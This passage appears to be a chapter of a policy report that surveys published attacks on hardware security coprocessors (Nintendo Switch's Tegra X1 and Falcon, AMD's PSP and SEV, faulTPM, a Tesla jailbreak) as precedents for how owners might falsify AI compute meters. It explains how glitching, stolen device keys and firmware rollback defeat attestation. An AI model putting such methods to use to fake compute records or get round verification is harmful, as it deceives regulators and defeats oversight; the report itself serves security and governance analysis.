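According to *CVE-2018-6242* in the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker needs physical access to the USB port and the ability to restart the device in recovery mode, both of which a console's owner has. The attack changes nothing permanently, so it has to be run again each time the device starts.

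That limitation can help an owner with something to hide. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, the other group's account, notes that the attack leaves the console's storage untouched, so Nintendo's software cannot detect it. Owners could switch between Linux and the original system as often as they liked. The owner of a compute meter with the same flaw could run altered firmware for months, then start the genuine firmware on the day of an inspection.

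### Why Nintendo could not correct consoles already sold

The X1 has fuses that can hold small patches to the boot ROM. But when a manufacturer burns the fuse that marks a chip as a finished product, the chip blocks further access to the patch fuses. This stops anyone from using a patch to weaken the ROM, but it also stopped Nvidia and Nintendo from correcting the flaw later. Temkin's report proposed no solution for devices already in customers' hands.

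Nintendo had sold millions of vulnerable consoles by then, according to *Full key extraction of NVIDIA™ TSEC*, a note by plutooo, one of the researchers who worked on the Switch. The flaw was also in Nvidia's Shield and Google's Pixel C, according to Tom's Hardware's *Reported Nvidia Tegra X1-Based Vulnerability Affects Every Nintendo Switch Made To Date*. Temkin believed that it affected every Tegra chip before the X2.

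The flaw has remained useful for years. *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit* describes how Yifan Lu disabled a Shield TV by installing the wrong file. Only Nvidia held the key that would have let him repair it through the recovery mode. He got around the signature check with a tool that ReSwitched had written for the Switch and others had adapted for older Tegra devices. This is typical of a class break, since Lu did not have to discover the flaw or write most of the software.

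### Several finders and willing owners

Nvidia kept the boot ROM's code secret, and the ROM blocks access to itself before handing over to the next stage. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) explains that several researchers got around this by glitching the supply voltage so that the chip skipped the instruction that blocks access. Others used a glitch to skip the signature check. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (2019) calls analysis of the ROM essential to defeating the chip's root of trust.

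Once the code was available, many people found the same error. fail0verflow calls it "so obvious" that someone was bound to release it. Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws*, a table that researchers maintain, dates the discovery to January 2018 and credits fail0verflow and the researcher shuffle2 with finding it first. It also lists several independent finders, including Temkin and ReSwitched.

Because many Tegra chips are in Android devices, fail0verflow told Google about the flaw and set a 90-day deadline that ended on 25 April. Temkin planned to publish on 15 June, or earlier if another group published first. Someone else made the flaw public on 23 April, and both groups then published their own work.

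Tom's Hardware wrote that neither group had said it told Nvidia. However, The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) quotes Temkin on her disclosure agreement with Nvidia. Nvidia declined to comment to The Register.

The flaw became public in April 2018, 13 months after the Switch went on sale, but researchers had already defeated other protections on the console. In 2017, plutooo and a colleague extracted a root encryption key through a different boot ROM error, in the code that wakes the chip from sleep. That December, plutooo and two others presented several attacks on the console at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany.

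Switch owners stood to gain from the flaw. Some wanted to run Linux or write their own games, and others wanted to play pirated ones. fail0verflow had been wary of publishing earlier console attacks because they might help pirates. A group called Team Xecuter announced that it would sell a product based on this flaw or a similar one. Because the device's owners had reason to break it, the Switch is a close precedent for a compute meter, except that console owners share their methods openly, while a company falsifying its compute records would try to keep its method secret.

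### The revised chip and the add-on boards

For new devices, Temkin suggested burning a correction into the patch fuses at the factory, and correcting the ROM of the next version of the chip if it had the same error. Nvidia's revised version is the Tegra X1+, codenamed Mariko. Switchbrew records that it fixes CVE-2018-6242 along with three other hardware flaws:

- The boot ROM restored memory settings after sleep without checking where they would write.
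- It restored the state of the encryption hardware without properly checking whether anyone had altered it.
- The graphics processor could read and write most of the console's memory, bypassing the unit meant to restrict it.

One weakness on Switchbrew's list has no recorded fix, although the researchers checked it only on the original chip. The encryption hardware stores a 256-bit key as eight 32-bit words and lets software overwrite one word at a time. An attacker can therefore search for each word separately instead of trying up to 2²⁵⁶ whole keys, which no computer could ever do. The separate searches take at most 8 × 2³² = 2³⁵ attempts in total, which an ordinary computer can make.

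Nvidia also hardened the revised chip against glitching. Bittner and colleagues found leaked source code for both versions of the boot ROM online. The newer code has safeguards like those in OpenTitan's firmware and also tracks whether the program has followed its expected path.

Attackers later used add-on boards to attack the revised chip by voltage glitching. Each board sits inside the console and repeats the glitch at every start, so the owner needs no laboratory after installing it. Bittner and colleagues cite Team Xecuter's Switch implant as proof that a board can do this.

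The revision still made the attack harder for owners. On the original chip, they needed a cable and free software. The revised chip requires a glitching board, which costs money, and someone has to open each console to install it. Installing the board may also leave traces that an inspector could find, while the USB attack leaves none. But the seller designs the board only once for each type of chip, and every installation after that is routine.

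### Voltage glitching on the Tegra X2

Nvidia introduced the Tegra X2 in January 2016 as the X1's successor. Tesla used the chip in its driver-assistance system, and Mercedes-Benz used it in its dashboard displays. The X2 does not have the USB flaw. To find out whether the X1's vulnerability to glitching was an isolated case, Bittner and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Berlin, tested an X2 on a development module that Nvidia sells to engineers.

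Device makers can run their own code on the X2's boot processor late in the boot, and this code can read part of the ROM. The researchers found that this part contains a second loader, which Nvidia uses for testing. It accepts a program over a serial connection, checks only that the data arrived intact, without verifying a signature, and runs the program with the highest privileges.

Fuses normally keep this loader switched off. Early in the boot, the ROM reads them to check whether the chip is a pre-production sample or is undergoing failure analysis. A chip in a finished product is neither, so the ROM skips the loader. The researchers glitched the supply voltage at this decision, and the chip started the loader anyway.

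An automated search took about eight hours to find the first two successful glitches. After that, the researchers could repeat the result in less than ten seconds, usually in less than two. They describe the equipment as cheap and readily available, though they had to remove components from the module and solder a connection to it. They also had help from the leaked source code of another chip, which they say greatly improved their understanding of the X2.

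Once they controlled the boot processor, the researchers extracted:

- the complete boot ROM, including its protected part;
- the fuses and registers that held keys;
- two fuse encryption keys, which unlock other keys stored in the ROM.

In a normal boot, the ROM blocks access to the fuse encryption keys after loading them, but the test route left them readable. The researchers used them to derive the key for Nvidia's second boot stage and decrypt that stage. They say an attacker could then decrypt the later stages that belong to device makers. Intel's low-power chips failed in a related way, through their debugging mode.

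The researchers infer from a patent and other documents that the ROM also contains secret keys for up to 63 device makers that buy the chip, who use them to encrypt what an untrusted factory burns into the fuses. Nobody can change these keys after production.

Nvidia repeated the experiments, confirmed that glitching affects the X2 and earlier chips, and said that all newer Tegra chips contained countermeasures. For existing chips, it suggested covering the circuit board with tough epoxy or metal shields and adding capacitors to smooth out glitches. Bittner and colleagues reply that someone exploiting a single device could move the chip to a custom board without these protections. An owner could do the same with an accelerator, although each one would take considerable work.

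The researchers doubt that any one defence is enough. Nvidia has patented a circuit that monitors one part of the chip for glitches from another part with a separate power supply. The researchers consider this promising but warn that it may miss some glitches, and that an electromagnetic pulse can cause similar errors without affecting the power supply. They recommend combining detection circuits with repeated checks in the code, which makes a successful glitch less likely but cannot rule it out.

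The study showed control of the chip on a development module, not in a car. The researchers argue that a small implant could take control in the same way each time a finished product starts. The implant could load unsigned code and then imitate the system's normal behaviour. They published in August 2021, more than five years after Nvidia introduced the chip. Researchers have also used voltage glitching against AMD's security coprocessors.

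### Nintendo's second line of defence

Nintendo could not correct the boot ROM of consoles it had already sold, but it found a partial fix in firmware. The X1 contains another security coprocessor, TSEC, which normally manages copy protection for video sent to a screen. In November 2018 Nintendo released firmware 6.2.0, which gave TSEC control of part of the boot. TSEC stopped the main boot processor, decrypted the next stage with its own keys and restarted the boot processor with clean code. plutooo notes that it no longer mattered whether someone had controlled the boot processor before.

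TSEC contains a Falcon, a small processor that Nvidia designed and has used for many tasks. In *Je Ne Sais Quoi*, hexkyz and SciresM (2021) trace it to older Nvidia GPUs, where it first controlled video decoding, and count ten units in the X1 that contain one. Only some Falcons have the cryptographic hardware for what Nvidia calls heavy secure mode. In this mode, a Falcon runs only Nvidia-signed code, and the rest of the chip cannot read its contents. Code in a separate boot ROM checks the signature. The Falcon can execute this code, but the researchers found no way to read it.

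The researchers obtained the keys from each major version of the new defence:

| Switch firmware | What Nintendo changed | How the researchers obtained the keys |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2.0 | Gave TSEC the task of decrypting the bootloader | Gave TSEC a false view of the chip's memory |
| 7.0.0 | Made TSEC bypass the unit that had supplied the false view, and added checks | Exploited the fact that the Falcon checks the signature before it decrypts the code |
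| 8.1.0 | Fixed every software flaw the researchers knew of | Interfered with the Falcon's boot ROM while it ran |

In the first of these attacks, TSEC's firmware read the settings of other parts of the chip to check that it was running on a genuine, unaltered system. The researchers controlled the memory-translation unit that these reads passed through, and used it to supply copies of the settings with the expected values. TSEC's own code was genuine and ran correctly. A security coprocessor that reads a compute counter through a path the owner controls could sign a false count in the same way, even if it ran only genuine code.

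### How the Falcon's secure mode failed

The researchers got their own code into secure mode by exploiting a signed program from the console's early firmware. The program copied data into memory without checking that it would fit, and it took the data's length from a field that the signature did not cover. The Falcon had no rollback protection for its most privileged code. According to Switchbrew, Nvidia cannot revoke signed Falcon code without new hardware, so an attacker can keep loading the flawed version even after Nintendo has issued a fixed one.

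The signature scheme had a weakness of its own. Instead of the usual private and public pair, the Falcon uses a single key both to make signatures and to check them. Write *E*ₖ(*x*) for the encryption of *x* with the key *k*, *m* for a hash of the program and its memory address, *s* for a secret in the chip, and *n* for a number supplied with the program. The signature is then

σ = *E*ₖ(*m*), where *k* = *E*ₛ(*n*)

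Nvidia always signs with *n* = 0, but the boot ROM did not check that *n* was 0. Someone who had already reached secure mode could learn the *k* for another value of *n* and use it to sign any program. The Falcon accepted that program as if Nvidia had signed it.

The forged signatures did not give the researchers every key. Some of the Falcon's keys depend on the signature of the program that requests them, so a program with a forged signature received different keys from a genuine one. SciresM and hexkyz also worried that Nintendo would counter their earlier attacks and cut them off from new keys, so they turned to the boot ROM.

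Memory transfers that began before the ROM started could continue while it ran and change its working data. Intel's CVE-2019-0090 involved a similar gap. The gap in the Falcon let the researchers run code in secure mode under any signature they chose. They recovered Nvidia's firmware signing key for TSEC, which is the value of *k* for *n* = 0. They consider the flaw impossible to fix on existing chips because it is in the hardware.

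The two researchers did most of this work in February 2019 and estimate that it took them 300 to 400 hours between them. That is roughly two months' full-time work for one person, which any company with a reason to falsify its records could afford. They worked out what the ROM did without ever obtaining its code, by watching which addresses it used and what it left behind in memory. They conclude that keeping code unreadable will not stop a dedicated attacker with enough time.

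Others confirmed parts of the result. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* describes running code in the high-security mode of a secure coprocessor, and Switchbrew names further researchers who found the boot ROM flaw independently. Later, plutooo extracted the secrets themselves, including *s*. He used his control of the main processor to lower the chip's supply voltage from software, and calculated the keys from a few thousand faulty encryption results. He published hashes of the keys, which let others check that they have the same keys without revealing them.

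According to Switchbrew, the boot ROM flaw was discovered in late 2018 but not publicly disclosed until January 2021. During those two years, an outsider relying on published research would have thought the secure mode was more secure than it was.

### What the Falcon results show about GPUs

hexkyz and SciresM also attacked a second Falcon in the X1, which manages power for the chip's built-in graphics processor. The same method worked, and they recovered that unit's signing key, which differs from TSEC's. This is direct evidence that the flaw extends to a GPU's own controllers. It also shows that one stolen signing key does not open every Falcon, because Nvidia gave these two units different keys.

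The researchers claim that the flaw affects every Falcon with the cryptographic hardware, but they do not describe testing a separate graphics card. Switchbrew's entry is narrower and lists TSEC in all Tegra devices.

Nvidia's own announcements suggest that the problem also affected its graphics products. The first version of NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2021) on GPU and Tegra hardware is dated 19 November 2021, the day hexkyz and SciresM published. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-23201* (2021), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, covers one of the flaws in that notice. According to the entry, a user with elevated privileges may be able to "generate valid microcode" for an internal microcontroller by loading and exploiting a vulnerable program. The affected products include the GeForce GTX 950 and 960 graphics cards.

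A related entry, INCIBE's *CVE-2021-23219* (2021), concerns access to protected information. It lists several of Nvidia's AI computers, including the DGX-1, the DGX-2 and the DGX Station A100. Each contains many chips, and the entry does not identify the vulnerable one, so it does not show that anyone had broken the A100 accelerator.

Neither entry names the Falcon, but the date and description make it very likely that both concern the same design, though this is an inference. The flaw that allows valid microcode has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and the one that exposes information scores 4.1.

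Nvidia advised limiting administrator and kernel access to trusted users, but this would not protect a verifier from an owner who already has that access.

We can infer little about the H100 and later accelerators from these results. hexkyz and SciresM studied version 5.1 of the Falcon and describe version 6, in the Pascal and Volta generations, as the latest. They mention a 2016 talk in which an Nvidia engineer discussed moving the company's future security hardware to RISC-V, a different processor design. They did not test the H100's security coprocessors, and a flaw in the Falcon's boot ROM need not exist in a newer one. But their work shows that Nvidia shipped one security design in many products, and that people trying to unlock a games console found a flaw that probably affected many other Nvidia products.

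### The Switch 2

Nintendo released the Switch 2 in June 2025. Switchbrew's list covers both consoles, and as of 28 July 2026 its hardware section included no flaw specific to the Switch 2. By then the console had been on sale for almost 14 months, slightly longer than the original Switch had been when CVE-2018-6242 became public.

The lack of a public break in the newer console is weak evidence that it is secure, since the Falcon flaw in the original Switch did not become public until about two years after its discovery. Nvidia and Nintendo had also learned from a long series of attacks before the newer console came out, so a longer wait for its first public break would not be surprising.

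## Firmware flaws and voltage glitching on AMD's Platform Security Processor, from 2018

AMD's security coprocessor, the Platform Security Processor (PSP), has a task closer to compute metering than those of Intel's engine or the Switch. In 2016 AMD announced a feature in which the PSP hides a cloud customer's data from the company that owns the server and sends the customer signed evidence that it is doing so. The feature is therefore meant to protect against the server's owner. Researchers, most of them at the Technical University of Berlin, have since run their own code on the PSP in three generations of server processors and copied the device keys that the evidence depends on.

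### What the PSP does

AMD introduced the PSP in 2013, and it starts before the x86 cores that run the operating system. As Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) explain in *faulTPM*, the PSP's boot ROM reads AMD's public key from the flash chip that also stores the BIOS, and compares a hash of the key with a value fixed in the ROM. If they match, secure boot continues with firmware that sets up the memory and other parts of the chip, loads the BIOS and starts the x86 cores.

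The PSP then switches to a small operating system that runs security programs, including a firmware TPM. A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, stores keys and can be set to release them only if the computer has started with the expected software. TPMs used to be separate chips, but many cheaper PCs now use the one in the PSP to meet Windows 11's TPM requirement. *Uncover, Understand, Own*, a set of researchers' slides on the PSP, mentions that a video service such as Netflix can also rely on the PSP to enforce copy protection on a computer it does not otherwise trust.

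Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), a feature for cloud customers, encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. The PSP creates the key, and the memory controller does the encryption. The provider's software can still start and stop the virtual machine but can read only encrypted data.

A customer also needs proof that SEV is switched on. Each processor derives a device key, the Chip Endorsement Key, from a secret in its fuses, and AMD certifies that key. The customer gets the certificate from AMD's server, checks that the chain of signatures leads back to AMD, and receives a hash of the virtual machine as the PSP loaded it. The customer sends confidential data, such as the key to an encrypted disk, only after these steps.

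### The first firmware flaws

In September 2017 Cfir Cohen of Google's cloud security team found a buffer overflow in the firmware TPM that a specially made certificate could trigger. He made the flaw public the following January. The Register's *Security hole in AMD CPUs' hidden secure processor revealed ahead of patches* (2018) reports that the PSP lacked the usual defences against overflows, including the two that researchers had to bypass on Intel's engine.

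Cohen described the flaw as remote code execution, which caused some confusion. A security executive told The Register that an attacker would already need physical or privileged access to the computer. Cohen then explained, in a message that the blog Firmware Security reproduced, that "remote" meant running code on the TPM and that the attack still required access to the local machine. AMD fixed the flaw with new firmware.

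A much louder dispute followed in March. CTS-Labs, an Israeli security company, sent AMD a report on 13 flaws on 12 March 2018 and published its findings less than 24 hours later. The industry norm is to give a vendor at least 90 days, according to Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018). CTS-Labs sorted the flaws into four groups:

| Group | What failed | Where an attacker could run code |
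|---|---|---|
| Masterkey | The signature check on the PSP's firmware | The PSP |
| Ryzenfall and Fallout | The commands that the PSP accepts from the rest of the computer | The PSP, or a privileged mode of the main processor that the operating system cannot see |
| Chimera | Exposed interfaces in AMD's Promontory chipset | The chipset's own processor |

All of them required administrator rights, and Masterkey also required a BIOS update and a restart. None required physical access.

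Many people doubted CTS-Labs' motives. Its report disclosed that it might have an economic interest in the companies it wrote about. On the same day, Viceroy Research, a firm that bets on falling share prices, declared AMD's shares worthless, and its founder told Motherboard that the firm was betting against the stock. CTS-Labs and Viceroy denied any financial relationship with each other, though TechPowerUp's *Viceroy Research and CTS-Labs Make Their Positions Known on "AMD Flaws"* (2018) adds that CTS-Labs confirmed sharing its research with stock research firms. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Israeli Security Company Attacks AMD by Publishing Zero-Day Exploits*, concluded that CTS-Labs had exaggerated its results and left AMD little chance to respond.

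CTS-Labs paid another security company, Trail of Bits, to check its work. In *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018), Trail of Bits confirmed that the flaws were real and that the demonstration code worked on the hardware it tested. It had advised CTS-Labs to report the flaws through a body that coordinates disclosures. Trail of Bits attributed the flaws to simple programming errors, unclear security boundaries and too little testing, and saw no immediate risk to most users.

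AMD confirmed the flaws on 20 March. In a statement reprinted in *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits* (Cutress, 2018), AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, said they were in the PSP's firmware and the chipset. AMD promised updates within weeks. Papermaster stressed that an attacker would need administrator access, which already gives unrestricted control of a computer.

CTS-Labs replied that AMD had built the PSP to keep some information from administrators, and pointed to a 2016 lecture in which AMD's own security architect presented SEV as a defence against rogue cloud administrators. CTS-Labs was right about this. Papermaster's argument holds for PC users, since an intruder who becomes administrator usually already controls the machine, but not for SEV's customers, whom SEV is supposed to protect from the administrator.

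CTS-Labs and AMD also disagreed about the fixes. CTS-Labs expected some to take months, since each motherboard maker would have to test AMD's new firmware on its own boards. It also claimed that part of Chimera was in the chipset's circuits, so fixing it would require a complicated workaround or new hardware.

### How one stolen key vouched for a false platform

In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) worked out what control of the PSP would mean for SEV, which CTS-Labs had not done. They used AMD's first-generation Epyc server processors, codenamed Naples.

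The PSP's operating system is supposed to verify each program's signature before running it, but a flaw in this check let the researchers load their own program. To do this, they needed to write to the flash chip that stores the BIOS, which a person can do with physical access to the chip. On some motherboards, the ordinary update tool can also do it, even over a network, because the maker does not check the signature on BIOS updates or lets the user turn the check off.

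The researchers replaced AMD's SEV firmware with an altered version that could read all of the PSP's memory. They used it to copy the device keys from three Naples processors. As proof, they signed the title of their paper with one of the keys, and anyone can check the signature with a certificate from AMD.

A cloud provider with one such key could pretend to offer SEV on any hardware. The PSP normally creates several short-lived keys and signs them with its device key. The dishonest provider instead generates these keys on an ordinary computer and signs them with the stolen device key. The customer checks the chain of signatures, sees that it leads back to AMD, and sends over the virtual machine. The provider computes the hash the customer expects and returns it. The customer then sends the disk key, and the provider can read everything.

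A cloud provider might fake SEV to steal data, but Buhren and colleagues also describe a commercial motive. Providers save memory by storing one copy of data that several virtual machines share, which SEV's encryption prevents. A provider that faked SEV could charge extra for the protection and still fit more customers on each server. An owner who falsified a compute meter would have a similar motive, since honest compliance costs money.

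The stolen key also threatened customers whose virtual machines ran on servers with no known flaw. Providers often move running virtual machines between servers, and the PSP on the first server encrypts the machine's memory for the PSP on the second. An administrator with a stolen key could pose as the second server. The first PSP, even running correct firmware, would accept the key's certificate and send the memory in a form the administrator could decrypt. The attack works only if the customer allows such moves, but most probably do, because providers use them to deal with breakdowns and heavy load.

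In a third attack, the researchers altered the SEV firmware to ignore a customer's ban on debugging, so the PSP decrypted the virtual machine's memory on request. For this attack, the attacker had to install the altered firmware on the customer's own server.

### Why the update did not restore trust

AMD had fixed the faulty signature check by the time the paper appeared, but Naples processors have no rollback protection, so an owner can reinstall a flawed firmware version.

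AMD told the researchers that it could not update the boot ROM, but that an update could change a fuse setting to make the chip accept a different firmware signing key. That would have shut out all the old releases at once. The researchers examined ten firmware files from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done this.

Switching keys would not have been enough anyway. Write *S* for the secret in the fuses and KDF for a key derivation function, a one-way calculation that turns a secret into a key. The device key on Naples was

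*K* = KDF(*S*)

with no reference to the firmware, so an update left a stolen key valid. SEV did let customers insist on a minimum version, but the SEV firmware itself reported the version, and altered firmware could report any number.

The researchers gave the stolen keys to AMD so that it could revoke their certificates, but in later work the team described these keys as impossible to revoke.

They proposed a design that takes the version into account. If *p* is the version of the PSP's operating system and *f* the version of the SEV firmware, the chip would calculate

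*S*₁ = KDF(*p*, *S*)
*S*₂ = KDF(*f*, *S*₁)
*K* = KDF(*S*₂)

The boot ROM would do the first step and then block access to *S*, so a key stolen through old firmware would not match the certificate for a newer version. AMD adopted a similar idea in the chain of hashed seeds that protects its newer server keys. Both designs allow for flaws in the firmware but depend on the boot ROM working correctly.

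### One glitch in the boot ROM

Two years later the Berlin team attacked the boot ROM itself. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) put their own public key in the flash memory, then used voltage glitching to disturb the check that compares the hash of AMD's public key with a value in the ROM. When a glitch succeeded, the ROM accepted their key as AMD's, and the chip then accepted any firmware they signed.

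The ROM's code had no known error here, so AMD had nothing to correct with an update. The PSP gets its power through a voltage regulator on the motherboard, and the researchers used a small microcontroller to make the regulator briefly lower the voltage at the right moment. The microcontroller cost about $30 and the device for writing to the flash chip about $12. The researchers did not need to know the ROM's code, whereas the team that glitched Nvidia's Tegra X2 had leaked source code to help them.

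They tested one Epyc processor from each generation that supported SEV at the time. After an initial search for suitable settings, the results were as follows:

| | Zen 1 (Naples) | Zen 2 (Rome) | Zen 3 (Milan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Epyc 7281 | Epyc 7272 | Epyc 72F3 |
| Attempts | 18,309 | 3,467 | 4,653 |
| Successes | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Success rate | 0.197% | 0.173% | 0.129% |

(Zen is AMD's name for the series of designs behind both its Epyc server processors and its Ryzen processors for PCs.)

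Fewer than one in 500 attempts succeeded, but after a failure the attacker only has to restart the machine, and the equipment made about 1,100 attempts an hour unattended. Buhren and colleagues give an average wait of 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3. Calculating the wait from the number of attempts per success gives somewhat different averages, about 27 and 41 minutes. The researchers warn that successes were unevenly spread over time, so neither set of averages can be used to predict how long an unlucky attacker might wait. Six successes are enough to show that the attack works, but too few to give a precise rate.

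A new processor took longer. The researchers adjusted the equipment by hand for about half an hour, then ran an automated search that produced a first success in less than six hours.

### Keys for every firmware version

The researchers used the glitch to obtain the old type of device key from all three processors. On the Milan chip, they also defeated the newer type, the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, which AMD had introduced because of the earlier kind of attack.

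The hashed chain described earlier used a single version number. AMD's actual scheme links eight of them, four of which it has reserved for future use. The others cover the PSP's operating system, a trusted environment for other programs, the SEV firmware and the main processor's microcode, the low-level instructions that control how its cores work. The chip starts from the seed *s*₂₅₅ and hashes it 255 − *v*₀ times, where *v*₀ is the first version number. It then puts a block of zeros in front of the result and hashes it once more,

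*t*₂₅₅ = H(0 ‖ *s*ᵥ₀)

and repeats the procedure from *t*₂₅₅ with the second version number, and so on through all eight.

The weak point was that the boot ROM takes the first number from a label in the firmware file. Normally AMD's signature guarantees that the label is true, but the researchers were now signing the file themselves, so they could label their own program as the highest version possible. The ROM then gave the program seeds from which they could calculate the key for every combination of versions, including versions AMD had not yet released.

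Insisting on the latest firmware would therefore give a customer no protection against this attack. Intel's replacement keys would also give no protection if someone learned the chipset key.

Buhren and colleagues suggest deriving the keys from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. No certificate from AMD would then match the keys that an attacker's program received. But every update would change the device key, even one unrelated to security, and a server could no longer report an older version than the one it was running for compatibility.

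Stopping the glitch itself is harder. The researchers see no point in authenticating the commands that the processor sends to the voltage regulator, because an attacker could replace the regulator. Moving the regulator into the chip would not stop glitches caused by electromagnetic pulses. Like the team that studied the Tegra X2, they recommend circuits that detect glitches and repeated checks.

### Whether physical access is a good objection

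The attacker's need for physical access is a weaker defence for SEV than it first appears.

In a description of SEV that Buhren and colleagues quote, AMD promises protection from a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre. Some of those administrators, along with maintenance and security staff, can open a server. The microcontroller is small enough to stay inside a standard server case and repeat the glitch each time the server starts. The researchers used this attack on a Zen 2 server that had AMD's latest SEV firmware, loading an altered version and decrypting a customer's memory. The attestation would still have looked correct, because it measures the customer's virtual machine and not the code the PSP is running.

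An attacker needs physical access only to a processor of the same generation as the one in the victim's server. They can buy one, extract its device key by voltage glitching, and use that key to deceive customers elsewhere.

This second attack would be less powerful against a compute meter. An SEV customer accepts any genuine AMD processor, so a key stolen from one chip can be used to impersonate any number of machines. A regulator with a register of accelerators would expect separate records from each one. A stolen key could falsify only the records of the chip it came from, so the owner would have to extract a key from every accelerator whose count they wanted to change.

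Those extractions might leave little for an inspector to find. The researchers attacked all three processors on the same motherboard, although it did not officially support the Milan chip. An owner could similarly remove a processor from its server, extract the key on a workbench and put the processor back. A seal on the server would show that someone had opened it, but the server's own motherboard would carry no marks from the attack.

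### faulTPM and the cost per machine

The Berlin researchers next applied the glitch to PCs. Jacob and colleagues attacked the firmware TPM on a Lenovo laptop and on desktops with Ryzen processors, covering Zen 2 and Zen 3. Their equipment cost about $195, more than half of it for spring-loaded probes that made soldering unnecessary.

The firmware TPM keeps its data in the BIOS flash chip, encrypted with keys that the PSP derives from a secret unique to the processor. The researchers glitched the boot ROM, ran a small program on the PSP and copied out the data needed to derive those keys. They could then decrypt everything the TPM had stored, regardless of the access conditions its user had set.

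With practice, the researchers needed two to three hours to attack a new machine. They could then repeat the attack on the same processor in about 15 minutes without another glitch, because the secret never changes and they only had to read the flash chip again. They note that an attacker could do the slow part before a laptop reaches its buyer and come back for the data later.

Windows' disk encryption, BitLocker, relies by default on the TPM alone, and the researchers decrypted such a disk. BitLocker can also require a PIN. A TPM limits the number of guesses, but an attacker who can read its stored data can guess without limit. The researchers estimate that a four-digit PIN would then last half a second and a 20-character passphrase about two years. A good passphrase still protected the disk because BitLocker mixes it into the encryption. The Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll did not mix in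 the PIN, so its disks had no protection left after the TPM failed. A compute meter can't be protected in the same way by a secret that the chip does not contain, because the owner would have to supply it.

The attack also lets someone alter the TPM's stored data, since the same secret yields the key that protects the data against changes. If a meter kept its running total in external flash memory, an owner who had extracted the chip's secret could write in any total they liked, instead of having to restore an old copy.

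On chips before Zen 3, a flaw in the cryptographic hardware let the researchers read the protected secret one byte at a time. Zen 3 blocks this, but the program they ran on the PSP could still make the hardware use the secret and then copy the result, which was enough for the attack to work.

Older chips are more vulnerable because they can be attacked without glitching. The boot ROM in Zen 1 chips and their Zen+ successors, probably all of them, has an overflow that Buhren and a colleague found and Jacob and colleagues later described. The ROM mishandles data from the flash chip, so an attacker only needs to be able to write to that chip, which privileged software can do in some cases. AMD corrected the ROM in later designs but cannot repair the processors it has sold. If the overflow also affects Naples, as the researchers suppose, switching those servers to a new firmware signing key would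 probably not have made them trustworthy either.

### Tesla owners and paid features

Some Teslas ship with hardware, such as heated rear seats, that owners must pay to unlock in software. The car's infotainment computer enforces the payment. In recent models, that computer uses an AMD processor whose secure boot is rooted in the PSP.

In August 2023, three doctoral students from the Technical University of Berlin and an independent researcher, Oleg Drokin, presented an attack on this computer at the Black Hat security conference. They used the same kind of glitch as before. HKCERT's *Tesla infotainment jailbreak unlocks paid features, extracts secrets* identifies the chip as a Zen 1 design.

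According to the abstract of the talk *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, the researchers could run any software on the car's computer, in a way that Tesla could not fix with an update. They could also extract a key unique to the car, which it uses to identify itself on Tesla's internal network. Engadget's *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free* includes Tesla's driver-assistance package, Full Self-Driving, among the features that an owner might unlock, but the abstract does not list this among the results.

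The attack required access to the computer's circuit board and, according to *Tesla Jailbreak Unlocks Theft of In-Car Paid Features*, some background in electronics. An owner who can take the car apart in a garage could meet these requirements fairly easily.

Tesla's situation resembles that of a compute regulator. The company relied on a security coprocessor to enforce a limit against the person who possessed the hardware, and that person would save money by defeating the limit. Hackaday's *Jailbreaking Tesla Infotainment Systems* (2023) quotes the researchers as saying that the stolen key also lets someone move a car's identity to another computer without Tesla's help. This is useful for repairs, which is partly how the researchers presented it. If a compute meter had the same weakness, an owner could run an accelerator without restriction while a different machine signed records in the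 accelerator's name.

### PlayStation 5 keys and newer AMD processors

Sony's PlayStation 5 uses a custom AMD processor. At the end of 2025, someone published what they claimed were keys from its boot ROM, according to Notebookcheck's *Sony faces an unfixable PS5 vulnerability as BootROM keys are dumped*. The keys are part of the chip, so Sony cannot change them on consoles it has already sold. TechSpot suggests that Sony may have to revise the hardware.

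The evidence for this leak is thin. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* says only that the keys have "allegedly" leaked, and both it and TechSpot rely on a blog called The CyberSec Guru to describe the consequences. Schneier's *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5* notes a similar, earlier claim by the security research group fail0verflow, which said it had obtained root keys that decrypt the console's firmware.

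Even if the new keys are genuine, they do not by themselves let an owner run unsigned software. Tom's Hardware says they can be used to decrypt and study the console's bootloader. That makes flaws easier to find, but changing the bootloader would require such a flaw or the private key that signs it. The case is therefore a possible loss of secrecy in an AMD design, and it is much weaker evidence than the Berlin team's signatures, which anyone can check.

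The Berlin papers cover processors up to Zen 3, so the success rates in the server and PC studies do not apply to Zen 4 or Zen 5. Jacob and colleagues wrote that preventing the glitch would require changes to the hardware or the boot ROM, which AMD could introduce in the next generation at the earliest. They noted that Intel had already added circuits to detect glitches to its security coprocessor. Later attacks on AMD's protections have also used the memory bus and the processor's microcode.

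## Nvidia's mining limiter and the 2022 theft of its signing certificates

In February 2021 Nvidia announced a graphics card that would run at about half speed when its owner mined Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Nvidia later called the restriction Lite Hash Rate. It is a useful precedent for a compute meter because Nvidia was trying to control what buyers did with their own hardware, and those buyers lost money by complying. The restriction failed within three weeks of the card's release because of a driver that Nvidia itself had published.

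A year later an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network, demanded that the company remove the limiter, and published two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates. Criminals used the certificates to pass malware off as Nvidia software, but could not use them to sign GPU firmware.

### A limit on one kind of work

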